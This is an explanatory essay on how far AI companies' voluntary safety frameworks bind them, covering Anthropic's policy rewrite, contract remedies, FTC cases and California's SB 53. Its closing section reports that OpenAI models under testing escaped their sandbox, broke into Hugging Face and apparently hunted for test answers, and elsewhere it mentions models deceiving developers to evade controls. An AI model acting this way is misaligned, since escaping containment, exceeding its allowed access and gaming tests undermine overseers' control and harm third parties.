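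Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, also argued that a company has a strong reason not to admit that a model is dangerous if doing so would trigger a ruinous pause. Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that unilateral commitments to pause had never been a good idea, and that he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of making them.

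Critics replied that Anthropic had benefited from that impression. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favor of arguments that the company itself found reasonable.

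Williams and Freund started out critical and became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. But they also think the old promise made it riskier for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards, because breaking the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. They don't think Anthropic would face the same reaction if it admitted to high risk in a Risk Report and defended the release anyway.

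The critics are right that the old promise was weaker than it sounded, so Anthropic also gave up less than the headlines suggested. In exchange, it made smaller promises that outsiders can check more easily, such as publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals, but says that these are not "hard commitments".

Anthropic can change all of this again. Its board must approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Anthropic (2026) lists three more versions by the end of May, including the one that let the Trust request outside reviews. California law now has its own rules on amending these documents.

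Other companies have also retreated from their safety commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each softened or dropped a promise to stop development when a model came close to a set level of danger.

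Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mainly using public documents. Five of the companies also completed a survey. Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so their grades may be harsher than other experts would give. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+.

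### Why vague promises are safer for companies

American securities law gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. Investors can sue a company that misled them with false statements, but courts dismiss claims based on *puffery*, meaning statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

Codes of conduct are often aspirational, meaning that they describe how employees should behave without guaranteeing that they do. In 2010 Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, resigned after an investigation found that he had violated the company's standards of business conduct. Shareholders sued, arguing that the company had misled them by promoting those standards while Hurd was ignoring them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017) because it considered the code aspirational.

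Another appeals court reached a similar result in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). The health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the law, and its code of ethics stressed the importance of compliance. In 2016 regulators stopped Cigna from enrolling new customers in some of its Medicare plans because of serious violations, and its share price fell. The court held that the statements were too generic to support a fraud claim. The statements also restated an existing duty, since Cigna had to follow Medicare's rules whether or not it said so.

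Companies that go into detail take a bigger risk. In *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014), the court that later decided *Cigna* let investors sue JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. The company had described its pollution-control equipment and the teams that monitored it around the clock. The investors alleged that it had not disclosed that these measures were failing to prevent serious pollution.

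An AI company that writes "safety is at the heart of everything we do" is in Cigna's position. If it writes "we test every model for six weeks before release" and tests one for only two weeks, it is much closer to JinkoSolar's. A lawyer who only wanted to prevent lawsuits would therefore keep the general statement and delete the specific one. This might be one reason companies remove numbers from their frameworks, though xAI's June 2026 framework gives no reason for dropping the honesty limit.

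Readers can apply the courts' distinction to safety policies. A sentence so vague that no conduct could prove it false should not count as an added constraint, however sincerely the company means it.

### The case for flexibility

Companies also have better reasons to avoid rigid promises, because nobody yet knows how to measure many of the dangers, and early rules can turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's first framework called for stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company decided that this level didn't justify them. It also found that testing its models every three months made its teams rush, so it extended the interval to six months.

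Karnofsky argues that companies should reduce risk as much as they can for a given amount of "business pain". He thinks a rigid commitment can force a company to devote a lot of resources to a modest benefit, or to the wrong problem, and that employees may then turn against safety rules in general. In his experience, goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic much better at stopping users from tricking its models into helping with biological and chemical weapons, which took coordinated work from many parts of the company. He is less impressed by the requirements for later models, which Anthropic had no realistic way to meet in time without a long pause.

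Karnofsky has an interest in this argument because it excuses the company he works for. But the examples are hard to dismiss. A company that promised in 2023 to use the same biology tests forever would now learn very little from them.

This is a good argument for letting companies replace their tests, but a weaker one for letting them lower their standards without warning. A framework could, for example, let a company switch to a new test as soon as an outside laboratory confirmed that it was at least as demanding as the old one, but make the company wait 90 days before raising the level of risk it would accept. If a rule proved unworkable, the company could exempt one model immediately and publish its reasons.

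A precise rule can be useful even when a company fails to meet it. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. If it had promised only to test its models "regularly", the delay would not have counted as a lapse. Anthropic judged that the delay had posed minimal risk and had improved the tests, and readers could decide whether they agreed.

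## Who can enforce a commitment and what a breach costs

Even a precise promise needs someone who will notice a breach and can act on it. When xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, critics could cite the number but could not make xAI withdraw the model.

Enforcement can also give value to a clause that only repeats the law, as it did for the monitored restatement in the scoring example. Suppose a police department promises its AI supplier that it won't use the model to search people's messages without a warrant. The law generally forbids such searches already, but the people searched may never find out, and those who do may wait years for a court to rule. If the contract lets the supplier inspect the department's logs and suspend service, the supplier becomes a second, faster enforcer that could notice an illegal search and cut off access the next day.

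### Five questions about a remedy

1. *Who would know about a breach?* A customer can see that a chatbot is offline, but not that the company skipped a safety test.
2. *Who may act on it?* The people a promise protects often have no right to enforce it.
3. *How fast can they act?* A supplier can suspend an account in minutes, while a lawsuit can take years.
4. *What do they obtain?* They might get money, a court order, the end of the contract or only an assurance that it won't happen again.
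5. *Can they afford to use the remedy?* For a use restriction, the enforcer is often the AI company that announced it, and the offender may be its biggest customer.

A low chance of discovery, a low chance of enforcement or a small penalty can each undermine a commitment, even if the other two are high. Suppose a company could save $20 million by breaking a promise. If outsiders have a 1 in 10 chance of finding out, and the authorities pursue half the breaches they learn about, the company has a 1 in 20 chance of being penalized. The penalty would have to exceed $400 million before the breach cost more than it saved, on average. If an outside auditor raised the chance of discovery to 1 in 2, that threshold would fall to $80 million. The calculation leaves out delay, reputation and conscience, but a right to inspect can deter breaches as much as a much larger fine.

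### Damages and termination

The usual remedy for a broken contract is enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. This works badly for use restrictions, because a customer that misuses a model has normally paid its bills. If a marketing firm breaks a ban on tracking people without their consent, those people are worse off, but the AI company has lost little that a court could price. The parties can agree in advance on a sum for each breach. American courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is a punishment.

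When a customer breaks the terms, an AI company can often end the contract without going to court. The company loses almost nothing by cutting off one of a million subscribers, but it loses a great deal by cutting off a government or a large corporation, which may also be able to do more harm with the model. Termination can also be too broad. If one department of a hospital misuses a model, the company will hesitate to cut off the doctors who depend on it. A contract that allows smaller steps, such as suspending a single user, gives the company a remedy it is more likely to use.

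### Why outsiders usually can't sue

The people a safety clause protects are rarely parties to the contract. In American law, an outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give outsiders that right. In *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court made it especially hard for outsiders to enforce a government contract that repeats a statute.

Federal law caps the prices drug manufacturers may charge certain health care facilities, mainly ones that treat poor patients. Manufacturers that want Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, to pay for their drugs must sign a standard contract with the federal health department, promising to respect the caps. Santa Clara County in California ran several of these facilities and sued nine manufacturers for overcharging. The statute gave the county no right to sue, so it relied on the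 contracts, which named facilities like its own as the recipients of the capped prices.

All eight justices who took part ruled against the county. The contracts had no negotiable terms and only repeated the statute, so a suit to enforce them was in effect a suit to enforce the statute, and Congress had left that enforcement to the health department. The Court also noted that the law restricted the department from revealing what each manufacturer charged. Congress would hardly have kept those prices from the facilities if it had wanted them to sue, because they needed the prices to tell whether they had been overcharged.

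The department's inspector general found that the department lacked the means to police the caps, and estimated that facilities had overpaid by $3.9 million in June 2005 alone. Congress responded in 2010 with audits, refunds and civil penalties, but still didn't let the facilities sue to enforce the caps.

Suppose an agency promises its AI supplier to obey surveillance law and then spies on someone illegally. Under the reasoning in *Astra*, that person would probably lose a suit based on the contract and have only the rights that surveillance law provides. A clause that goes beyond the law gives outsiders a better argument, because the Court stressed that the county in *Astra* had not accused the manufacturers of breaking any duty found only in the contracts. Outsiders could still lose if nothing in the text suggested that the parties wanted them to enforce the clause. An AI company could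 ask for a sentence giving outsiders the right to enforce it, but the Court left open whether a federal agency may agree to one.

### When the customer is the government

The supplier can enforce its own contract, but federal procurement law was not designed to let suppliers restrain the government. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that most of the standard rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Under contracts that follow it, the government can order changes to the work or end the contract simply because it wants to. A supplier that objects typically has to keep performing while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, and the remedy is usually money.

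If the supplier discovered that an agency was using its model to track protesters in breach of such a contract, it would generally have to keep the service running and file a claim, which might not be decided until long after the protests had ended. Even then, the supplier would be seeking compensation for harm done mostly to the protesters rather than to itself.

The Pentagon also buys AI through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside both the standard regulation and the Contract Disputes Act, so the parties have only the remedies they negotiate. A supplier with enough bargaining power could get better remedies than the ordinary process offers, such as a right to suspend service at once or a ruling from an arbitrator within days, but one in a hurry could end up with no dispute process at all. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement of July 2025, worth up to $200 million, was an other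 transaction, according to Tillipman. When a company doesn't reveal which kind of contract it has signed, outsiders can't tell what it could do about a breach.

Sometimes a contractor, rather than the developer, holds the government contract. Anthropic's Claude also reaches classified military networks inside software made by Palantir, a defense contractor. In such cases, the developer's rights depend on its commercial agreement with the contractor, which may differ from the contractor's agreement with the government.

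Termination is a limited remedy because a supplier can't end a contract over a misuse until the misuse has happened, and the government may refuse to stop using the product. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude, and that if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

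### When companies mislead the public

Consumer protection agencies can act on a public promise even if nobody bargained for it. In the United States, the FTC can pursue a company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their choices, including how it handles their data. The consequences of a broken promise depend heavily on which law the authorities use.

The dating app OkCupid told users it would share their personal information only in certain circumstances. According to the FTC, it then gave an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos, along with location data, when none of those circumstances applied. OkCupid's founders had invested in the company, which The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* identifies as the AI company Clarifai. Clarifai says it has since deleted the photos and the facial-recognition models it trained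 on them.

The FTC alleged that OkCupid and its parent, Match, had worked to conceal the sharing since September 2014. The agency opened its investigation only after a newspaper story in 2019 and had to go to court to get information from OkCupid. In March 2026 the companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and agreed not to misrepresent their privacy practices in future. They paid no penalty because the FTC cannot fine companies for this type of violation.

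Meta, the owner of Facebook, fared much worse in New Mexico, where a jury found in September 2026 that it had willfully broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 43,899,720 times by misleading users about their data, misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks, 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*). The law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the penalty could have reached $219 billion. In October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $570 per violation (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). A higher court could still change that amount.

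New Mexico could seek a penalty for each willful violation under its own statute, whereas the FTC had to rely on a general ban on deception that provides no fine for a case like OkCupid's. The difference in cost therefore doesn't show that Meta's conduct was worse. If New Mexico's penalty had applied to each of the three million photos, even the $570 rate would have come to about $1.7 billion.

The FTC can collect large sums from a company that violates one of its orders. In 2012 it ordered Facebook not to misrepresent its privacy practices. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, to settle charges that it had violated that order (FTC, 2019). OkCupid paid nothing in its settlement, but the settlement may make another broken promise expensive.

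Facebook's 2019 settlement also made future breaches easier to detect. An outside assessor has to check the company's privacy program every two years, without relying mainly on what management says. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has to certify every quarter that the company is complying, and could face personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. A voluntary AI safety framework could include a similar outside check, but a company can't create criminal penalties for its own executives.

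The FTC has also used its deception power against AI companies, though often for exaggerating what their products can do. Inside Privacy's *FTC challenges deceptive artificial intelligence claims* describes an April 2025 settlement with Workado over performance claims. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, alleging that some of its customers, many of them small business owners, had lost as much as $250,000 after relying on its promises. The case ended with an $18 million judgment, but MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026) reports that the settlement suspended most of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay. A young AI company with little money could likewise avoid paying most of a judgment over a broken safety promise.

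Neither case involved a safety commitment, but newer ones might. In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, seeking information about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. On the same day, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts for allegedly misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI responded that it had introduced parental controls and other protections for young users.

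The states have a recent precedent for treating safety claims like privacy claims. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports a separate verdict from March, in which a jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe Instagram and Facebook were and had put young users at risk, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Besides seeking money, Florida's attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order could bind OpenAI more tightly than any of its own policies.

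Government enforcers also choose which promises to enforce. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes a proposed FTC policy statement warning that companies may be deceiving consumers if they steer their models' outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. Federal officials could therefore consider a company's advertised safeguard deceptive even if state officials require it.

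Deception law also does little when a company drops a promise openly. When Google removed its ban on weapons work, people who read its new principles could see that the ban was gone. An enforcer would have had a much stronger case if Google had kept the ban on its website while developing weapons.

### Investors and accident victims

Securities law protects people who bought shares because of a false statement. If an AI company described safety tests to investors and its share price fell when a newspaper revealed it had skipped them, the investors could sue for their losses. They would usually have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The lawsuit would not compensate people hurt by the undertested model, and investors would recover little if the share price barely fell on the news.

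False statements to the government can bring a different claim under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who cheat the government out of money. Shadow AI Watch (2026), relaying an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists the act among the laws the Justice Department can use when AI tools are part of government-funded programs. Private individuals can also sue under the act on the government's behalf and keep a share of what they recover. If an AI company lied about its safeguards to win federal payments, an engineer might be the person most likely to know, and would have both the right to sue and a financial reason to do so.

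Someone injured by an AI system may be able to sue its developer for negligence even if they never read the developer's commitments. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. A published commitment can help them, because it suggests that the developer knew about the danger and thought the precaution was practical. Breaking it doesn't by itself prove negligence, since a company may promise more care than the law requires.

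One company's promise can also affect what courts expect of its competitors. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that judges often look at what similar companies do when deciding what care was reasonable. If experts approve of a precaution and it becomes common in the industry, an injured person can cite the precaution in a case against a developer that never promised to take it. Wildeford draws on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who argue that existing law could already cover cases such as a carelessly developed AI that creates a destructive computer worm.

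Voluntary commitments can raise the standard of care the law requires. If enough developers test whether their models give help with biological weapons, a court may decide that every careful developer does so. The original promise would then add less to the law than it did at first, partly because it had helped make such testing standard practice.

Negligence law is weak when the possible harm is enormous, because a developer can pay for a crashed computer network but not for a pandemic. Wildeford points out that Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911, but that some AI disasters might leave no opportunity to write better rules afterwards.

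### Stopping a breach before it happens

A remedy normally follows a breach, but software can sometimes enforce a commitment before it is broken. An AI company can refuse to give certain customers access, train its models to decline certain requests, and monitor what customers do so that it can block them. Tillipman thinks such controls may achieve what contract terms can't, because they can prevent prohibited conduct at the moment it would occur. OpenAI relies on these controls in its Pentagon contract.

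The company first needs to see how customers use the model. It usually can if it runs the model on its own servers and keeps records of requests. It may see nothing if the customer runs the model on an isolated network or has downloaded it. A customer who has downloaded the model may also be able to train it to stop refusing requests.

Even a company that sees every request may not know whether a given request is legal. "Show me where this phone was on Tuesday" looks the same whether or not a judge has signed a warrant. Software can enforce "no searches of phone locations" much more easily than "no unlawful searches of phone locations". The second rule only restates the law, but the company could add a check on whether officers are obeying it by making them upload the warrant before the model will answer.

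Automatic blocking also makes mistakes, and when forbidden requests are rare, most of the blocked requests can be legitimate. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of forbidden requests and wrongly stops 1 percent of the others. If 100 out of every million requests are forbidden, the filter will stop 90 of them and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Customers will not tolerate that for long. A company could instead have the filter flag requests for human review, but some forbidden ones would go through before anyone looked.

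Someone at the company needs the authority to block a customer. An engineer who notices a breach on Friday night can't do much if only the sales director may suspend the account. If a company wants its controls to work against large customers, it should decide in advance who can use them and protect that person from pressure to preserve revenue.

Finally, the contract must not override the supplier's technical controls. Tillipman asks whether the contract or the software prevails if a customer may use a model for anything lawful but the supplier's software blocks a lawful request. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon told officials to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That instruction could cover software restrictions as well as written rules. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for civilian agencies, has drafted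 a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

Under a clause like that, a supplier might be able to keep a filter that blocks illegal requests, but not one that enforces its own additional restrictions. It could still end up arguing with the agency over what the law allows. A supplier that plans to rely on technical controls should therefore insist on a term giving them priority over the customer's general right to use the model.

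### Do penalties discourage promises?

One objection is that companies will promise less if the penalties for breaking promises increase. A company that has never said anything about privacy can't be accused of breaking a privacy promise. The FTC took action against OkCupid for ignoring its privacy policy, but a rival that openly sold its users' photos might have faced less risk from a deception claim. Lawyers could reasonably advise AI companies to delete every specific sentence from their safety frameworks.

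The objection is most convincing for ambitious goals. An honest company may not know whether it can secure its models against the best hackers by 2028. If missing the deadline could cost it billions, it may not set one, and the public will get neither the goal nor reports on progress. Wildeford also sees voluntary commitments as a way to find out which precautions work before legislators require them, and laws would be worse with fewer of these experiments.

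Companies make promises to gain things like customers, recruits and friendlier regulators. People should trust a promise more when breaking it has serious consequences for the company, so careful companies have a reason to accept that risk. If enforcement leads companies to make fewer promises, some of those that disappear will be ones they never meant to keep, and losing those would make the rest easier to believe. A company that promises nothing still faces some legal risk, since a court can judge it by precautions that its competitors have made standard.

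Enforcers can also treat an honest failure differently from a lie. They could reserve large penalties for companies that conceal a breach, as the FTC says OkCupid did, and go easier on a company that promptly reports a missed target and explains how it will catch up. This would penalize false promises without discouraging ambitious ones. It would not affect companies that prefer to say as little as possible, which is one reason legislators have started to require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks.

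## Laws that hold companies to their own safety documents

California was the first state to make AI companies' safety frameworks legally binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and penalizes them for breaking it, but lets them choose most of its content. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, as saying that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

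This makes it harder to compare a commitment with the law. Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every model before release. Legislators did not require that promise, but breaking it is now illegal in California. The developer can also end the legal duty by deleting the promise.

### What SB 53 requires

The strictest duties apply to *large frontier developers*. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reprints the statute, defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

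Their frameworks need to cover only catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A framework can therefore satisfy the law without mentioning stalking or everyday fraud.

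The statute lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but for most of them it only asks the company to describe its approach.

| Subject | What the law requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Describe how it defines and tests them | How dangerous a model must be to cross one |
| Protections | Describe how it applies them after an assessment | Which protections, and how strong |
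| Outside assessors | Describe how it uses them | Who they are, what they see and when |
| Internal use | Describe how it manages the risks of models it uses itself | How much risk it accepts |
| Changes | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Whether to weaken the framework |

A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, but the public can't obtain that summary.

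The rule on changes is weak. A company can loosen its framework without advance notice, and the statute gives nobody the power to reject its justification for the change. Anthropic's promise to publish a new version by the day it takes effect still goes slightly beyond California law.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The grounds include missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and failure to follow the framework. To penalize a company for not following its framework, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that it misled anyone, which a deception claim would require. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover failure to follow the framework.

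SB 53 also makes breaches easier to discover. Companies may not retaliate against employees who manage these risks for reporting a suspected violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act will not bind anyone until it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after reaching a deal with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that large developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to frameworks, much as in California. The original version covered models that took both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, but the amended version matches California's definition, according to MultiState's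 *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

In New York, a first violation can cost up to $1 million, the same maximum as in California, but developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write and enforce rules. If the department specified what a framework must contain, some promises that now go beyond the law would only restate it. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

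The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but Gallagher notes that it did not propose replacing them with a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

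Neither an executive order nor a recommendation to Congress can repeal a state statute. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) was still advising California on how to implement SB 53. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so an agency and a developer could in principle agree on terms that displace part of it.

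### What the EU requires and what its Code adds

The EU's AI Act regulates the developer's conduct more directly. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information about their models to businesses that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Further duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

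A separate, voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Gallagher compares it to the California and New York laws because companies that sign it also have to write a safety framework and follow it.

| Subject | What the Act requires for models with systemic risk | What signing the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave | Independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions |
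| Risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | A written framework with risk tiers and criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable |
| Incidents | Report serious ones without undue delay | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| Publication | No duty to publish a safety framework | A public summary of the framework, if needed to assess or reduce the risks |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta's most powerful models. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies with the Act, whereas Meta has to show that its own methods are adequate.

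Much of the Code therefore makes a vague legal duty specific. The Act's "assess and mitigate" is as open to argument as "reasonable care", and a company that signs the Code gives up some of the arguments it could have made. A company that promised its customers today to mitigate systemic risks in Europe would only be restating the Act. A promise to hire outside evaluators would go further than the company's existing duties if it hadn't signed the Code.

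Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million in California. But the Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, so missing a deadline in the Code doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act would not change these dates.

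### One promise in 2023, 2025 and 2026

The same commitment can add a lot to existing law in one year and nothing in another. For example, a California company above both of SB 53's thresholds might promise, "We will publish a framework explaining how we limit catastrophic risks from our most capable models, and we will follow it."

| Date of the promise | State of the law | What the promise adds in California |
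|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | No law requires a framework | Publishing one and following it |
| July 2025 | SB 53 is still a bill | The same |
| October 2025 | The governor has signed SB 53, but it isn't in force | Up to three months of earlier publication |
| July 2026 | SB 53 is in force | Nothing |

From January 1, 2026, a promise to publish a safety framework no longer adds anything to the law, but the company gains a legal reason to keep it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies pledged to publish frameworks by a deadline they set themselves. According to Gallagher, xAI met the deadline with a draft that was mostly placeholders, and published a fuller version six months late. It faced no legal penalty, but a large developer that fails to publish a compliant framework in 2026 could have to pay one.

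The July 2026 promise would still add something for a company with revenue of $400 million, since SB 53 doesn't require such a company to have a framework. It would also add something if it covered harms too small to count as catastrophic. And if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the promise would again add something even for the largest companies.

The contents of the framework need to be compared with the law separately. "We will define thresholds for dangerous capabilities" restates the law. "An outside laboratory will test every model before release" adds to it, because California only requires the company to describe how it uses outsiders. "We will announce changes 90 days in advance" also adds to it. Once the company voluntarily puts these two promises in its framework, the attorney general can enforce them. But the company can remove the testing promise whenever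 it likes, and the promise to announce changes with 90 days' notice.

The companies that made the White House commitments of 2023 intended them to last only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text doesn't specify whether a state law counts, or whether the eight promises expire together or one at a time.

SB 53 covers only some of the issues in the pledge. Both deal with testing for weapons risks and the security of model weights, but the companies also promised to help people recognize AI-generated audio and images and to study bias and privacy, which SB 53 doesn't require. A company that treated the whole pledge as expired because of SB 53 would be dropping promises that the law doesn't cover. It is more sensible to read each promise as lasting until a law covers its subject. Drafters could avoid the problem by naming the law, or the kind of law,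 that will end each promise.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after it took effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment in OpenAI's own framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" in its compliance. OpenAI read the framework more narrowly and said the model didn't need these safeguards, because tests and internal experts had found no ability to work independently for long periods.

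OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. In the report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". But according to Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

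SB 53 raises two questions here. The first is whether OpenAI made a misleading statement about its compliance. The good-faith exception would protect it if it honestly and reasonably read its framework as it claims. The second is whether OpenAI followed the framework. Under the statute's text, a sincere misreading is no defense on this question, so a judge would have to decide what the framework's wording meant.

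No penalty or ruling on the allegation has become public. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

In September the Midas Project made a second set of allegations. By then OpenAI had published a new document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini reports that OpenAI promises in it to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

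OpenAI repeated that it was confident in its compliance. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no category for loss of control.

This allegation looks stronger than the first because it depends less on interpreting an ambiguous sentence. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its framework. If it assigned them privately, it still had to publish a summary of the results when it released the models. Its best defense is probably that the tests it published cover the same risks, which would be hardest to show for loss of control.

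Even if the Midas Project is right, the penalty would be small. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so $1 million is to OpenAI what $1 is to a person worth $730,000.

### The attack that SB 53 didn't cover

The law was even less useful in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with the usual safety filters off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped from an isolated test environment and apparently looked for the answers to the test.

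OpenAI didn't have to report the attack under SB 53, according to KQED, because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of safety test. But the statute also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion for such tests might not apply. OpenAI would still be the first to judge whether its models had deceived it and how much the risk had grown.

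Critics also asked whether OpenAI had followed its own framework before the attack. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that one of the models seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cybersecurity ability. The framework called for safeguards before development of a model at that level could continue. OpenAI hadn't released the model, but SB 53 requires frameworks to cover extensive internal use too.

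In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, regards the law's failure to cover the hacks as a mistake. In November, Ziosi still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California needed.

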